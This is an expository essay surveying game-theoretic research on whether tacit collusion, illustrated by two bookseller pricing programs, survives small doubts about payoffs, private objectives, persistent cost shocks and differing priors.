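In 1993 Carlsson and van Damme studied global games, in which each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. They showed that in two-player, two-action games these errors, however small, can eliminate an equilibrium even if each player would strictly lose by departing from it. Kajii and Morris took a more general approach in 1997, counting a game as close to the original if, with high probability, every player knows that their own payoffs are exactly the original ones. In the remaining cases the payoffs can be almost anything, and the players can have any private information about whether such a case has arisen.

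Kajii and Morris also found a simple condition that guarantees robustness. Suppose each player is willing to play their part in an equilibrium if they think the other is likely enough to do the same. If the minimum probabilities the two players require add up to less than 1, and each would strictly lose by departing from the equilibrium, then it is robust and no other combination of actions is. In a symmetric game, each player's minimum must therefore be below 1/2, so each does better by playing their part even if the other is only 50% likely to do so. Game theorists call such an equilibrium risk-dominant.

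Chassang and Takahashi (2011), in *Robustness to incomplete information in repeated games*, extended this approach to repeated games. Their results are easiest to state with payoffs rescaled so that mutual cooperation gives each agent 1, mutual defection gives each 0, a lone defector gets b, and a lone cooperator gets −c. In the running example, subtracting 1 from every payoff and halving the result gives b = 1.5 and c = 0.5.

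When everyone knows the payoffs, grim trigger sustains cooperation if

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ b − 1,

which is the threshold of 1/3 found earlier. The loss c does not appear, because a firm that is certain its rival will cooperate has no reason to worry about being cheated.

### A rare temptation

The 2009 working paper, Chassang and Takahashi's *Robustness to Incomplete Information in Repeated Games*, opens with an example in which c does matter. Suppose a number from 1 to 100 is drawn at random each week. If the number is between 1 and 99, the payoffs are the usual ones. If it is 100, the first bookseller is tempted, meaning that undercutting pays it so much that it will undercut whatever its rival does. The first bookseller sees the exact number. The second is equally likely to see the correct number or the one just below it.

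Both firms have a discount factor of 0.45, well above 1/3, and try to play grim trigger. If the rival cooperates, cooperating is worth 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.82, and undercutting is worth 1.5. If the rival undercuts, cooperating is worth −0.5 and undercutting is worth 0. If the rival is equally likely to do either, cooperating is worth 0.66 and undercutting is worth 0.75, so a firm undercuts whenever it thinks its rival is at least as likely to undercut as to cooperate.

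1. The first bookseller sees 100 and undercuts.
2. If the second bookseller sees 100, it knows that the first is tempted, so it undercuts as well.
3. If the second bookseller sees 99, the true number is equally likely to be 99 or 100. There is at least an even chance that the first will undercut, so the second undercuts.
4. If the first bookseller sees 99, the second is equally likely to have seen 99 or 98. Having seen 99, it would undercut by step 3, so the first undercuts too, although it isn't tempted.

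The same two steps apply to 98, then 97, and so on down to 1, so both firms undercut in the first week whatever the number is. They do so even if it is 50, when both know that nobody is tempted, both know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels. Making the temptation a one-in-a-million event only lengthens the chain, much as reliable messages did in the electronic mail game.

With a discount factor of 0.6 the chain breaks at step 3. Cooperating with a cooperator is now worth 2.5, so at even odds cooperating is worth 1 and undercutting still 0.75. The second bookseller keeps its price high after seeing 99, and the first has no reason to undercut unless it is actually tempted. In general, cooperation is the better choice at even odds if 1/(1 − δ) − c exceeds b, or equivalently if

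δ/(1 − δ) > b − 1 + c.

In the running example the right-hand side is 1, so grim trigger is robust when δ is above 1/2. This matches Maor and Solan's cutoff for nearly known discount factors.

### One period at a time

The example uses one particular kind of doubt, but Chassang and Takahashi prove that grim trigger, above the same threshold, withstands every sufficiently small doubt of the kind they consider. The proof relies on what they call the one-shot robustness principle. Each point in the repeated game has a corresponding one-period game, whose payoffs include the discounted value of what the players' strategies prescribe afterwards. An equilibrium of the repeated game is robust if and only if, at every point, the actions it prescribes are robust in the corresponding one-period game by at least a fixed positive margin.

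This leaves little to check for grim trigger. After someone has defected, defecting is the best choice whatever the other player does, so a small doubt cannot change that. As long as everyone has cooperated, cooperation must be risk-dominant in the one-period game, which the even-odds calculation above tests.

The proof also shows how much damage a given doubt can do. Let ε be the probability that payoffs are not the expected ones, and p the confidence that each firm requires before it will cooperate. By a result of Kajii and Morris, the firms have the beliefs they need to cooperate in the one-period game (common p-belief that payoffs are normal) with a probability of at least

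1 − ε(1 − p)/(1 − 2p).

At a discount factor of 0.6, p is 1/3, and a 1 per cent doubt about payoffs can stop cooperation at most 2 per cent of the time. At a discount factor of 0.51, p is about 0.48, and the same doubt could stop cooperation up to 13 per cent of the time. At a discount factor of 0.5, this limit is no longer guaranteed.

Kajii and Morris's condition requires the two firms' required probabilities to sum to less than 1, so one firm's patience can make up for the other's impatience. With grim trigger, a firm with a discount factor of 0.45 must be 61 per cent confident that the other will collude, and a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 must be less than 6 per cent confident, so the sum is well below 1. Chassang and Takahashi assume that both players have the same discount factor. If their principle also holds when the discount factors differ but are known, this pair could collude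 robustly, while two firms at 0.45 could not.

Robust collusion need not last forever. The definition requires players to follow the strategy with high probability at each point, and grim trigger prescribes permanent defection after the first undercut. If a temptation to undercut arrives once in a hundred weeks, two patient booksellers using grim trigger would collude for about a hundred weeks on average and then compete permanently.

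### Punishing only the cheat

Under grim trigger, a firm whose rival undercuts it loses c that week and then, like the rival, loses all future cooperation. Chassang and Takahashi show that selective punishment, which punishes only the firm that defected, does better. After one firm undercuts, it must keep its price high while the other firm undercuts it. Each week, a public random draw extends the punishment with a fixed probability, and otherwise both firms return to cooperating. If the punished firm refuses to keep its price high, its punishment continues. If both firms depart from the plan in the same week, both defect from then on.

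The table compares the two strategies for the booksellers when the discount factor is 0.45 and the punishment continues each week with probability 0.3. Each entry is the total discounted value to a firm deciding what to do while cooperation still holds.

| | Grim trigger | Selective punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate, rival cooperates** | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| **Undercut, rival cooperates** | 1.50 | 1.54 |
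| **Cooperate, rival undercuts** | −0.50 | 0.58 |
| **Undercut, rival undercuts** | 0 | 0 |

Under selective punishment, a firm does better by cooperating, whatever it expects its rival to do. The second bookseller keeps its price high even when it sees 100 and knows that the first is about to undercut, because it will be compensated afterwards, so the chain of reasoning that made grim trigger fail stops at its second step. The first bookseller accepts its punishment because doing so is worth about 0.08, while refusing is worth about 0.04. The firms return to colluding after about a week and a half on average.

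Selective punishment is a strict equilibrium, and therefore robust, if δ/(1 − δ) exceeds both b − 1 and c. In the running example both equal 0.5, so the threshold for δ is 1/3, the same as when everyone knows the payoffs. A rare temptation barely reduces the payoffs of patient colluders who use the right strategy.

To find that strategy, two programs that have never communicated would both have to identify who cheated, play so that the cheat loses money for a while, and coordinate on when to stop. Chassang and Takahashi show that such an equilibrium exists and withstands small doubts, but they do not model how players would arrive at it.

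### When being cheated is expensive

Chassang and Takahashi distinguish two motives for defecting. The predatory motive, measured by b − 1, is the gain from cheating a partner who cooperates. The preemptive motive, measured by c under grim trigger, is the wish to avoid cooperating while the other player defects. Grim trigger keeps the predatory motive as weak as possible but strengthens the preemptive one, because it gives the cheated player nothing for cooperating. Selective punishment weakens both motives.

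Ignoring the preemptive motive can lead to the wrong conclusion about which conditions favour cooperation. In one example, two firms run a joint venture and can each divert effort to a side project. Suppose the firms become more dependent on each other, so that a firm's payoff from leaving, b, falls from 1.5 to 1.4, while its loss from being left behind, c, rises from 0.5 to 0.8. With known payoffs, the threshold for cooperation falls from 0.33 to 0.29, so greater dependence appears to help, but the threshold for robust cooperation with grim trigger rises from 0.50 to 0.55.

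The loss c has a larger effect when c is 2 and b is still 1.5. The table gives the discount factor above which each kind of cooperation is possible.

| | c = 0.5 | c = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Known payoffs** | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| **Robust, grim trigger** | 0.500 | 0.714 |
| **Robust, selective punishment** | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| **Robust, any strategy** | 0.333 | 0.664 |

The last row comes from a formula Stahl published in 1991, which Chassang and Takahashi reproduce. When c is 2, strategies more elaborate than selective punishment can do slightly better by letting the cheated firm undercut for many weeks instead of returning to joint cooperation.

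When a firm that is cheated loses 2 (c = 2), permanent defection is the only robust equilibrium for discount factors below 0.664. At a discount factor of 0.6, for example, grim trigger would easily sustain collusion between two firms if payoffs were known. But cooperation in every later week is worth only 1.5 to a firm, less than the 2 it loses by being cheated, so no equilibrium can have one firm keep its price high while the other undercuts. In the remaining equilibria, both firms cooperate or both defect at every point. They therefore always share the same future, and neither can be compensated for being cheated. Defection is then risk-dominant, and a small doubt is enough to unravel collusion.

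The change at the threshold is abrupt. Chassang and Takahashi find that once there is an equilibrium in which one firm cooperates while the other defects, firms with small doubts about each other's payoffs can still reach essentially every payoff they could reach without those doubts.

For sellers, c depends on how much a firm loses when a rival undercuts it. In the original units, a lone cooperator gets 0 when c is 0.5 and −3 when c is 2. A bookseller that loses all its customers for a week but has no other costs earns nothing, so its loss cannot exceed the profit it would have made under competition. Dividing that profit by the gain from colluding gives a c of at most 1/(3 − 1) = 0.5. If competition would leave almost no profit, c is close to zero and the preemptive motive nearly vanishes. The model therefore suggests that small doubts are most dangerous to collusion among firms that have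 paid for stock or capacity and would lose money if a rival undercut them.

### Doubts that last

In the main model, payoffs are drawn at random each week, independently of the past. A bookseller that undercuts because it was tempted reveals nothing about its payoffs the next week. But a rival program built to maximise market share would have the same objective every week, so each of its prices would give evidence about that objective.

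In an appendix, Chassang and Takahashi allow shocks to persist, and their results still hold if private information about past shocks quickly becomes public. In their example, one player sometimes learns one period early that the game is about to end, and the other finds out once it has ended. The end is permanent, but the information about it is private for only one period. They say the equivalence fails when private information is long-lived. Permanent defection remains an equilibrium under every doubt in their main model, but it may not when private information lasts, because a player could gain from building a reputation. Lasting private objectives can therefore help or hinder collusion, and they need a separate analysis.

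The shocks must also be uniformly small over the whole future. If payoffs could instead fall to zero for good after some date, however distant, the players would be in a game with a known end. They would defect in the last period with nonzero payoffs and, working backwards, in every earlier one. Permanent defection would be the only robust equilibrium, however patient the players were.

Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, take a different approach that is closer to doubt about what kind of agent the rival is. They measure how risky a cooperative equilibrium is by comparing it with the equilibrium in which everyone always defects, which they regard as the only safe one. If a firm thinks its rival is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, the calculation is the same as for the rare temptation, and the threshold in the running example is again 1/2.

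Selective punishment does not lower this threshold. A rival that always defects never accepts its punishment, so the firm it cheats loses c and gets no compensation. In Chassang and Takahashi's model, selective punishment works because a tempted firm returns to normal the following week and wants to resume cooperation. If the booksellers are unsure whether the other program will ever cooperate, the relevant threshold is 1/2, however well designed the punishment is. The discussion-paper version, Spagnolo and Blonski's *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, finds that permanent defection risk-dominates every cooperative equilibrium for a significant range of payoffs and discount factors.

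Whether risk dominance appears to predict how much people cooperate depends on which cooperative strategy one assumes. In a 2012 experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, noise sometimes changed the players' intended moves. Many players used strategies resembling tit-for-tat, but the risk dominance of tit-for-tat did not explain how much they cooperated. *It's Payback time* reanalyses the same data using Payback, a similar strategy that, unlike tit-for-tat, can form an equilibrium in that setting. It finds that risk dominance based on Payback can explain the pattern. This supports the general idea that risk dominance predicts cooperation, but a criterion that fits only once the right strategy is known is harder to use for predicting collusion in a new market.

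### Different starting beliefs and noisy observation

Chassang and Takahashi's main model also assumes a common prior, so both players start with the same probabilities for everything that might happen. There is no obvious reason for pricing programs from different suppliers to share one. The results all still hold if the priors differ slightly, but large differences make robustness much harder to achieve. An equilibrium then survives only if, at every point, only the prescribed actions remain after repeatedly discarding any action that does worse than some alternative whatever the other player does.

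Grim trigger fails this test however patient the firms are, because a firm convinced that its rival will defect does best to defect too. Selective punishment passes because it makes cooperation the better choice whatever the firm believes. Firms can therefore robustly reach essentially the same payoffs with or without a common prior, but without one they can't use grim trigger to do so.

All of this assumes that firms see each other's actions. If they see only a noisy public outcome, such as total sales, very patient firms can still sustain nearly all the folk theorem payoffs, but the outcome must be more informative than the standard folk theorem requires. It must let firms statistically distinguish every combination of actions, including those in which both depart from the plan. With two firms and two prices there are four combinations, so at least four different public outcomes are necessary.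 The standard theorem can hold with fewer because it only requires deterring one firm from departing alone, while robustness also depends on what a firm expects if its rival departs at the same time.

### Doubts far up the chain of beliefs

So far, a small doubt has meant that the original payoffs were very likely before anyone learned anything. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, use a weaker notion of closeness. They consider an agent's beliefs when it is about to act, and require them to be close to the original ones only up to some finite order. An agent might be nearly certain of the payoffs, nearly certain that its rival is nearly certain, and so on for fifty levels, while its beliefs at the fifty-first level could be anything. In the electronic mail game, the payoffs that both players eventually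 know had only a 49 per cent chance at the start. That is too low for Kajii and Morris to count the game as nearby, but a player who has received a hundred messages has beliefs close to common knowledge in Weinstein and Yildiz's sense.

An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the other agents that treats them as reasoning in the same way. Weinstein and Yildiz show that when an agent has several rationalizable actions, some slight change in beliefs can make any given one of them the only rationalizable action, and it remains the only one under further small changes. Game theorists often use extra criteria to choose among many equilibria, but this result implies that any robust prediction made with such a criterion would also hold without it.

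*Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2012) extends the result to infinitely repeated games. The folk theorem allows payoffs ranging from barely better than the worst that the others can force on each player to full collusion. For almost any combination of these payoffs, if the players are patient enough, some nearby beliefs make an outcome with approximately those payoffs the only rationalizable one, and the players expect it. This holds even if the discount factor and the fact that the game repeats are common knowledge, so that only the payoffs within each period are in doubt. A small doubt could therefore destroy collusion or make it inevitable, depending on beliefs that nobody could measure.

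They illustrate the method with a prisoner's dilemma played exactly twice. If the payoffs were known, both players would defect both times. Suppose agent X is nearly certain that it is in this dilemma and that its rival will defect in both rounds. But X gives a small probability to quite different payoffs that reward cooperation for its own sake, and under those it expects its rival to cooperate. X defects in the first round. If its rival cooperates, X concludes that the payoffs must be the ones that reward cooperation, and it cooperates in the second round.

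Agent Y is also nearly certain of the dilemma, but believes that it is probably facing an agent like X. Y can therefore obtain cooperation in the second round by cooperating in the first. With the payoffs of the running example and no discounting, Y gets 0 in the first round and 4 in the second, which is better than 1 in each. If two agents like Y meet, both cooperate in the first round, which surprises both. Each infers that the payoffs reward cooperation, and both cooperate again. For equilibria, the 2012 paper constructs beliefs that avoid such surprises.

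The theorem proves that such beliefs exist, but not that they are common or that real agents would come to hold them. A regulator that knew the firms' beliefs to the fiftieth level could not rule out either collusion or competition on that basis. Weinstein and Yildiz call it an important drawback that their constructions may rely on agents whose view of the payoffs is far from the original model.

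Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that the 2007 theorem in effect drops every assumption of common knowledge about payoffs, which makes the test of robustness unnecessarily demanding in many settings. This objection matters for sellers in the twice-played dilemma, where X and Y cooperate only because each can learn its own payoffs from its rival's move. A bookseller can usually read its own profits from its accounts. The temptation that unravels grim trigger, however, can arise in an ordinary way, when a firm needs cash this week.

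## Can agents collude when their objectives stay private for the whole interaction?

When an agent's private objective lasts for the whole interaction, each price it sets is evidence about its later prices, which isn't true of a temptation that passes within a week. An agent can therefore learn from its rival's prices and choose its own to influence what the rival concludes.

### How doubt can make cooperation possible

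Suppose the two booksellers will compete for exactly 1,000 weeks and both know it. If the payoffs are also common knowledge, both undercut in the last week and, working backwards, in every earlier one. Infinite repetition avoids this problem. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) proved in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a small doubt of the right kind about payoffs also avoids it.

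In their main model, one player thinks that the other might be able to play only tit-for-tat. The steps below use the rescaled payoffs of the previous section, in which each firm gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1.5 and the other gets −0.5. Payoffs are not discounted, and the second bookseller thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the first can play only tit-for-tat.

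1. If the first bookseller ever departs from tit-for-tat, it reveals that it is an ordinary profit-maximiser. Both then defect until the end and earn 0.
2. With n weeks left, the second bookseller can cooperate until its rival defects and then defect for good. This earns n against tit-for-tat and loses at most 0.5 otherwise, so it is worth at least 0.1n − 0.5.
3. An ordinary first bookseller can imitate tit-for-tat. Its total payoff then stays within 2 of its rival's, so it shares in any long run of cooperation. If it undercuts instead, it gets at most 1.5 and then nothing. Imitation is certain to be better when more than 52 weeks remain.

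There are many equilibria, but in all of them the number of weeks in which either firm defects has a limit that does not depend on the length of the game. If we exclude equilibria that both firms could improve on together, neither firm defects while more than 53 weeks remain, so they collude for at least the first 947 weeks. With a doubt of 1 per cent instead of 10, the 53 weeks become 503. Kreps and colleagues point out that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last much longer.

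Cooperation can survive even if the second bookseller knows that the first is an ordinary profit-maximiser, as long as the first is not sure that the second knows. The first still imitates tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive its rival, and the second acts as if deceived because that is more profitable. The same argument works when the doubt is at any higher level of belief, so cooperation lasts until near the end as long as it is not common knowledge that the first bookseller is ordinary. Doubt at a high level of belief therefore sustains collusion here, although similar doubt made it unravel in the previous section.

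No objective that simply adds up weekly payoffs would produce tit-for-tat behavior, so Kreps and colleagues also consider doubt about the weekly payoffs themselves. Each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers cooperating with a cooperator to cheating one. Long cooperation is then an equilibrium, but only if both players have this doubt. If everyone knows that one player has the ordinary payoffs, that player defects in the last week whatever happens, and cooperation unravels week by week back to the first. Even when both players have the doubt, there are also equilibria without long cooperation, whereas the tit-for-tat model rules such equilibria out.

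Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model in an experiment and report that it appears to predict behaviour well. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that uncertainty about the end date can also make cooperation possible, even when the departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is very small.

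### Pretending to be stubborn

A reputation can also help agents move from a poor arrangement to a better one. In *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games* (Rasmusen, 2017), two players each choose a number from 0 to 100. If the numbers match, both players do better the higher the number is, and if they don't match, both lose. Neither player gains by undercutting the other, so the game is more like choosing between collusive prices than deciding whether to collude.

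In a 20-round game, two players each choose a number every round. If both choose x, each receives x, and if their numbers differ, each loses 500. Players who always choose 5 earn 100 in total. But suppose there is a tiny chance that a player is stuck on one number for the whole game. If player 1 suddenly chooses 100, player 2 concludes that player 1 is stuck there and does best to follow. Player 1 loses 500 once and then earns 100 in each of the other 19 rounds, for a total of 1,400. Player 2 earns the same, so it benefits even if player 1 was only pretending to be stuck. Player 1 gains from switching unless the original number was at least 70, since 20 × 70 = 1,400. (Rasmusen prints 92.5 for this threshold.) In a long enough game, every equilibrium in which players don't randomise comes close to the best average payoff.

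This is harder with more players. When four players are stuck on 5 and being in the larger group matters more than the number chosen, one player who moves to 100 won't persuade anyone to follow. The move may still be worth trying if each of the others has, say, a 1 per cent chance of being stuck on exactly 100, because two players at 100 can persuade the rest to switch.

The same doubt can prevent collusion when the players want different arrangements. Suppose two firms can divide their customers in two ways. Each firm gets 3 under its favourite division and 1 under the other, and both get 0 if they choose different divisions. If the firms are sure of each other's objectives, either division is an equilibrium. But if each firm might be the kind that always chooses its favourite, each can refuse the other's favourite by pretending to be that kind, so neither division survives as an equilibrium.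 In the equilibrium that remains, both firms choose at random and expect 0.75 each, less than the 1 they would get by accepting the other's favourite.

If only one side might be committed to a tough line, that side can take nearly all the gains from coordinating. Pęski (2014), in *Repeated games with incomplete information and discounting*, gives the example of a labour union bargaining with a firm that the union believes might be committed in this way. A 2005 result by Cripps and colleagues implies that, if both are patient enough, even a firm that isn't committed gets close to its best outcome of 4, while the union gets close to 0. Private objectives can therefore affect how the gains from coordinating are divided, as well as whether there are any.

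### What it costs to keep cartel members honest

Firms in a real cartel usually have a more mundane secret, their production costs. Ideally, they would all charge a high price and let the firm with the lowest costs make the sale. *Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2004) examines why they may not manage this.

In one of their examples, two firms sell identical goods. Each firm privately draws a new unit cost every period, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Customers buy one unit in total and will pay up to r, which is at least 1. If the firms compete, a firm with cost θ charges (1 + θ)/2, the firm with the lower price makes the sale, and each earns 1/6 on average.

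Suppose that the firms instead agree to charge r and to give the sale to whichever reports the lower cost. A firm with a cost of 0.8 would then report 0.1. To prevent this, the scheme has to make honesty pay at every level of cost, and the price of doing so follows from one comparison. A firm can always imitate another whose cost is slightly higher than its own. It would then earn what that firm earns, plus its own saving on every unit it sells. An honest firm must get at least this much, so its profit is

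profit at cost 1, plus the expected sales of every type with a cost between θ and 1, added together.

If the lower-cost firm always makes the sale, a firm with cost 1 never sells and earns nothing, and a firm with cost t sells with probability 1 − t. Adding up these probabilities from θ to 1 gives a firm with cost θ a profit of (1 − θ)²/2. The average profit is 1/6, exactly what competition yields, and it does not depend on the price r. The firms can charge more than they would under competition, but then they need price wars after low prices to keep high-cost firms from posing as low-cost ones, and the profit lost in those wars cancels the whole gain.

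Alternatively, both firms can charge r whatever their costs and split the market equally. A firm with cost θ then earns (r − θ)/2, or (2r − 1)/4 on average. Neither firm can gain by misreporting its cost, because the price and the split don't depend on it.

| Average profit per firm and period | r = 1 | r = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Competition, or any symmetric scheme in which the cheaper firm always sells** | 0.17 | 0.17 |
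| **One rigid price** | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| **Cheaper firm sells at r (if costs were public)** | 0.33 | 0.83 |

The rigid price wastes money because the higher-cost firm makes half the sales. Athey and colleagues prove that it is still the best symmetric scheme for patient firms if the distribution of costs is log-concave (as the even spread here and many standard distributions are) or if r is far enough above the highest cost. They call a scheme symmetric if all firms share equally in every punishment and reward.

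A rigid price also makes it easy to tell cheating from a fall in costs. When every firm is supposed to charge r, any other price is cheating, and the firms can punish it without knowing anyone's costs.

The firm that drew the lowest cost is the most tempted to cheat. If its cost is 0, undercutting doubles its sales and gains it r/2 once, but it then earns 1/6 per period instead of (2r − 1)/4. The lost profit deters it if its discount factor is at least 0.63 when r is 2, or 0.86 when r is 1. Somewhat less patient firms can still collude if a firm that draws a low cost may drop to a lower fixed price without retaliation. An outsider could easily mistake such a cut for the collapse of the cartel.

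### Giving up sales today for sales tomorrow

Colluding firms can earn more by favoring different firms at different times. Athey and Bagwell (2001), in *Optimal Collusion with Private Information*, find that in the most profitable schemes, a firm with high costs gives up sales now and gets a larger expected share later. If there are finitely many possible cost levels, firms whose discount factor exceeds some threshold below 1 can earn as much as if costs were public. When their costs happen to be equal, they shift sales to the firm that gave them up earlier, because doing so then doesn't raise total production costs.

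*Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks* (Athey and Bagwell, 2004) describes a simple version, the "odd-even" scheme. For illustration, suppose the price is 2 and each firm's cost is drawn again every period, with equal chances of being 0 or 1. In odd periods the firms announce their costs. If the announcements differ, the firm that announced the low cost makes every sale. Otherwise they split the market. A high-cost firm that claims to have a low cost gains an extra half of the market, whatever its rival announces. It earns 1 on each unit, so lying raises its profit that period by 0.5.

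In the following even period, a firm that won the whole market gives up 38 percentage points of its usual 50% share. Nobody knows next period's costs yet, so each firm expects to earn 1.5 per unit. At a discount factor of 0.9, the lie costs the firm 0.9 × 1.5 × 0.38, or about 0.51, slightly more than it gains. A firm that really has a low cost earns 2 per unit today, so reporting it truthfully gains the firm 1, and it is willing to give up the same 0.51.

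This works because a firm with high costs today expects lower costs tomorrow. If costs never changed, a high-cost firm would earn 1 per unit in both periods and a low-cost firm would earn 2. Both would then be willing to trade sales tomorrow for sales today at the same rate, so any loss of later sales large enough to stop the high-cost firm from lying would also stop the low-cost firm from claiming its sale today.

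Persistent costs create another problem, because rivals infer a firm's future costs from what it does now. Athey and Bagwell note that a firm gains from a reputation for high costs, since its rivals then price less aggressively in later periods. If costs are permanent and firms are very patient, the incentive to appear high-cost can be so strong that no equilibrium gives the sale to the lower-cost firm in every period. Where such an equilibrium does exist, firms earn no more than they would under competition.

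The published version, *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks* (2008), finds that the rigid price is again optimal for patient firms when costs are permanent and their distribution is log-concave. When costs sometimes change, firms do better if efficiency influences who sells. With two cost levels, they can do as well as if costs were public, if they are patient relative to how long a cost lasts.

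These results assume that customers buy the same amount at any price up to r. A supplement to *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks* (2008) shows that full rigidity need not be optimal if demand falls as the price rises, though it remains optimal if demand is sufficiently inelastic. Pęski shows that if the best monopoly price depends on a firm's cost, as it does in ordinary models of demand, then for sufficiently patient firms no equilibrium in which every type behaves the same way is efficient.

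The important difference for learning agents is how much they must work out under each scheme. Athey and colleagues suggest that a rigid price may describe tacit collusion, while the more profitable schemes suit a few well-organised conspirators who communicate and keep track of who owes what. Communication may not be necessary. Chan and Zhang cite a 2007 result by Hörner and Jamison in which firms that never communicate come close to the full collusive profit as they become very patient. But programs that learn by trial and error would find a single price much more easily than a system of debts.

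### Strategies that work whatever the rival wants

The booksellers could avoid the problem of beliefs if each had a strategy that was a best response whatever the other's objective was. In 2009 Hörner and Lovo studied such strategies, which form what they call belief-free equilibria. As Pęski describes them, players can reveal their types at the start, and no player would gain by misreporting even if it knew the other's type, so the probabilities it assigns to the other's possible types don't affect its decision.

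The rigid price can be an equilibrium of this kind. Suppose each firm knows its own payoffs, every possible type earns a positive payoff from its share of sales at the collusive price, and rivals can reduce any type's payoff to zero by pricing low enough. All types then prefer the collusive price to a long price war. Pęski shows that in a broad class of oligopoly games, patient firms can sustain such arrangements whatever they believe about each other's types, and without revealing their own. Because each firm's payoffs depend only on its own type, a given price war hurts a deviator equally whatever its rivals' types are.

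But whether agents can collude depends on which objectives are possible. A program that cares only about its share of sales would undercut its rival rather than accept an even split at a high price. Undercutting gives it the whole market for a week and at least half afterwards, because the worst its rival can do is match its lowest price. At a discount factor of 0.9, it would need 55 per cent of the market not to undercut (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50). A profit-maximising rival could offer that share, but without a way to prove objectives, other profit-maximisers would also claim to care about market share.

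Belief-free strategies can also be less profitable. In another of Pęski's examples, two firms choose quantities, and each has a high or a low cost. The efficient plan lets only the lower-cost firm produce, or picks one at random if their costs are equal. Suppose a high-cost firm producing alone would earn 7 at its own best quantity but only 1 at a low-cost firm's quantity. If it reports its cost honestly, it earns nothing against a low-cost rival and 3.5 on average against a high-cost one. If it claims a low cost, it earns 0.5 on average against a low-cost rival and 1 against a high-cost one. When the rival is equally likely to have either cost, the firm expects 1.75 from honesty and 0.75 from lying, so it is honest. But it would lie if it thought the chance of a high-cost rival was below one in six, so whether the plan works depends on the firms' beliefs.

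Pęski's main theorem covers all equilibria, including those that depend on beliefs, in games with a sufficiently rich set of belief-free equilibria. It shows that when players are very patient, every equilibrium payoff is close to one they can reach by revealing information in only finitely many periods. He builds these payoffs in stages, starting with play in which nobody reveals anything. He then alternately adds a long stretch in which all types act alike and a period in which types partly or fully separate, always checking that no player would do better by walking away. One period of revelation is enough in oligopoly games, but some efficient equilibria in the bargaining between the union and the firm need many, separated by stretches in which both sides act tough.

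The theorem applies to most two-player games in which only one side has private information, and to many games with private information on several sides, but it does not apply to some two-player games with private information on both sides. It also assumes that everyone knows the discount factor, so it does not cover the case Maor and Solan studied, in which players' patience is private.

### What agents can learn by watching

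If the agents' objectives don't change, the agents may eventually learn each other's objectives, and their initial uncertainty would then stop mattering. Whether that happens depends partly on what each agent can observe.

The simplest case is when prices are public. If the two firms start from the same prior and drew their types independently, each can use past prices to calculate what the other must believe about its type. Once those prices make it 99 per cent likely that a firm is of a particular type, that probability is common knowledge.

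Private observations are harder, because each agent may learn the truth without knowing whether the other has. Cripps, Ely, Mailath and Samuelson studied this in 2008 as "common learning". Suppose that two programs privately gather data on whether a third seller is aggressive, and that their errors are independent. After enough weeks, each has a 99 per cent chance of being at least 99 per cent sure of the true answer, whichever it is. A program this sure assigns a probability of at least 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent, to being right and the other being equally sure. By the two checks that define common p-belief, the truth is then common 0.98-belief. Cripps and his co-authors proved that agents also reach approximate common knowledge when their errors are correlated, provided that there are finitely many possible signals and that signals keep arriving in the same way. With infinitely many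 possible signals, they may fail to, much as in the electronic mail game.

Pęski also cites work by Fudenberg and Yamamoto on players who start without knowing the game's payoffs. If their signals are informative enough, they can learn the state quickly, and patient players can reach the same payoffs as if they had known it from the start.

Rival firms choose what their prices reveal. Under a rigid price, firms charge the same amount whatever their costs, so even a thousand weeks of price data cannot be used to infer those costs. An ordinary bookseller that imitates tit-for-tat also reveals nothing about its objective until near the end of the interaction. Collusion can last in these cases even though the agents have learned nothing about each other's objectives, and watching for longer would not resolve their uncertainty.

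### Starting small

Firms can also test each other while little is at stake. Athey and Bagwell cite Watson (2002), who studied relationships whose stakes change over time while each side's private information stays fixed. The earlier example of a rival with only a 40 per cent chance of being patient shows how this can help.

In that example, cooperation gives each firm 2 per week more than the competitive payoff, while a lone defector gets 3 more and a lone cooperator gets 1 less. A patient firm with a discount factor of 1/2 expects 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 = 1 from cooperating on all its titles and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from undercutting, so it undercuts. If the firms instead raise prices on only 78 per cent of their titles in the first week, and on the rest once neither has undercut, a patient firm expects about 0.96 from cooperating and 0.94 from undercutting, so it cooperates. An impatient rival, with a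 discount factor of 1/4, gets 2.34 by undercutting a patient firm at once and 2.31 by waiting a week and then undercutting on every title. It therefore undercuts in the first week, which reveals that it is impatient.

A smaller start is less risky only if the firms then expand slowly. If they began with 10 per cent of titles and moved straight to all of them, an impatient firm would cooperate for a week and cheat when it could gain more. With these payoffs, impatient firms will cheat at the start only if the stakes grow by at most a third each week. Starting at 10 per cent, the booksellers would need nine weeks to reach full collusion.

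The plan depends on how impatient the impatient type is and on how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be that type. Two firms with different estimates might choose different starting points or growth rates, and each could read the other's caution as a sign of bad intentions.

### When the agents start from different beliefs

Most of the arguments above assume a common prior, which AI agents built and deployed by different parties may not have. In a trained neural network, a "belief" about another agent may be a complicated property of the system that nobody chose directly. Agents could reasonably hold different priors about a stranger's objective, and because private objectives are hard to observe, experience may not make their beliefs converge.

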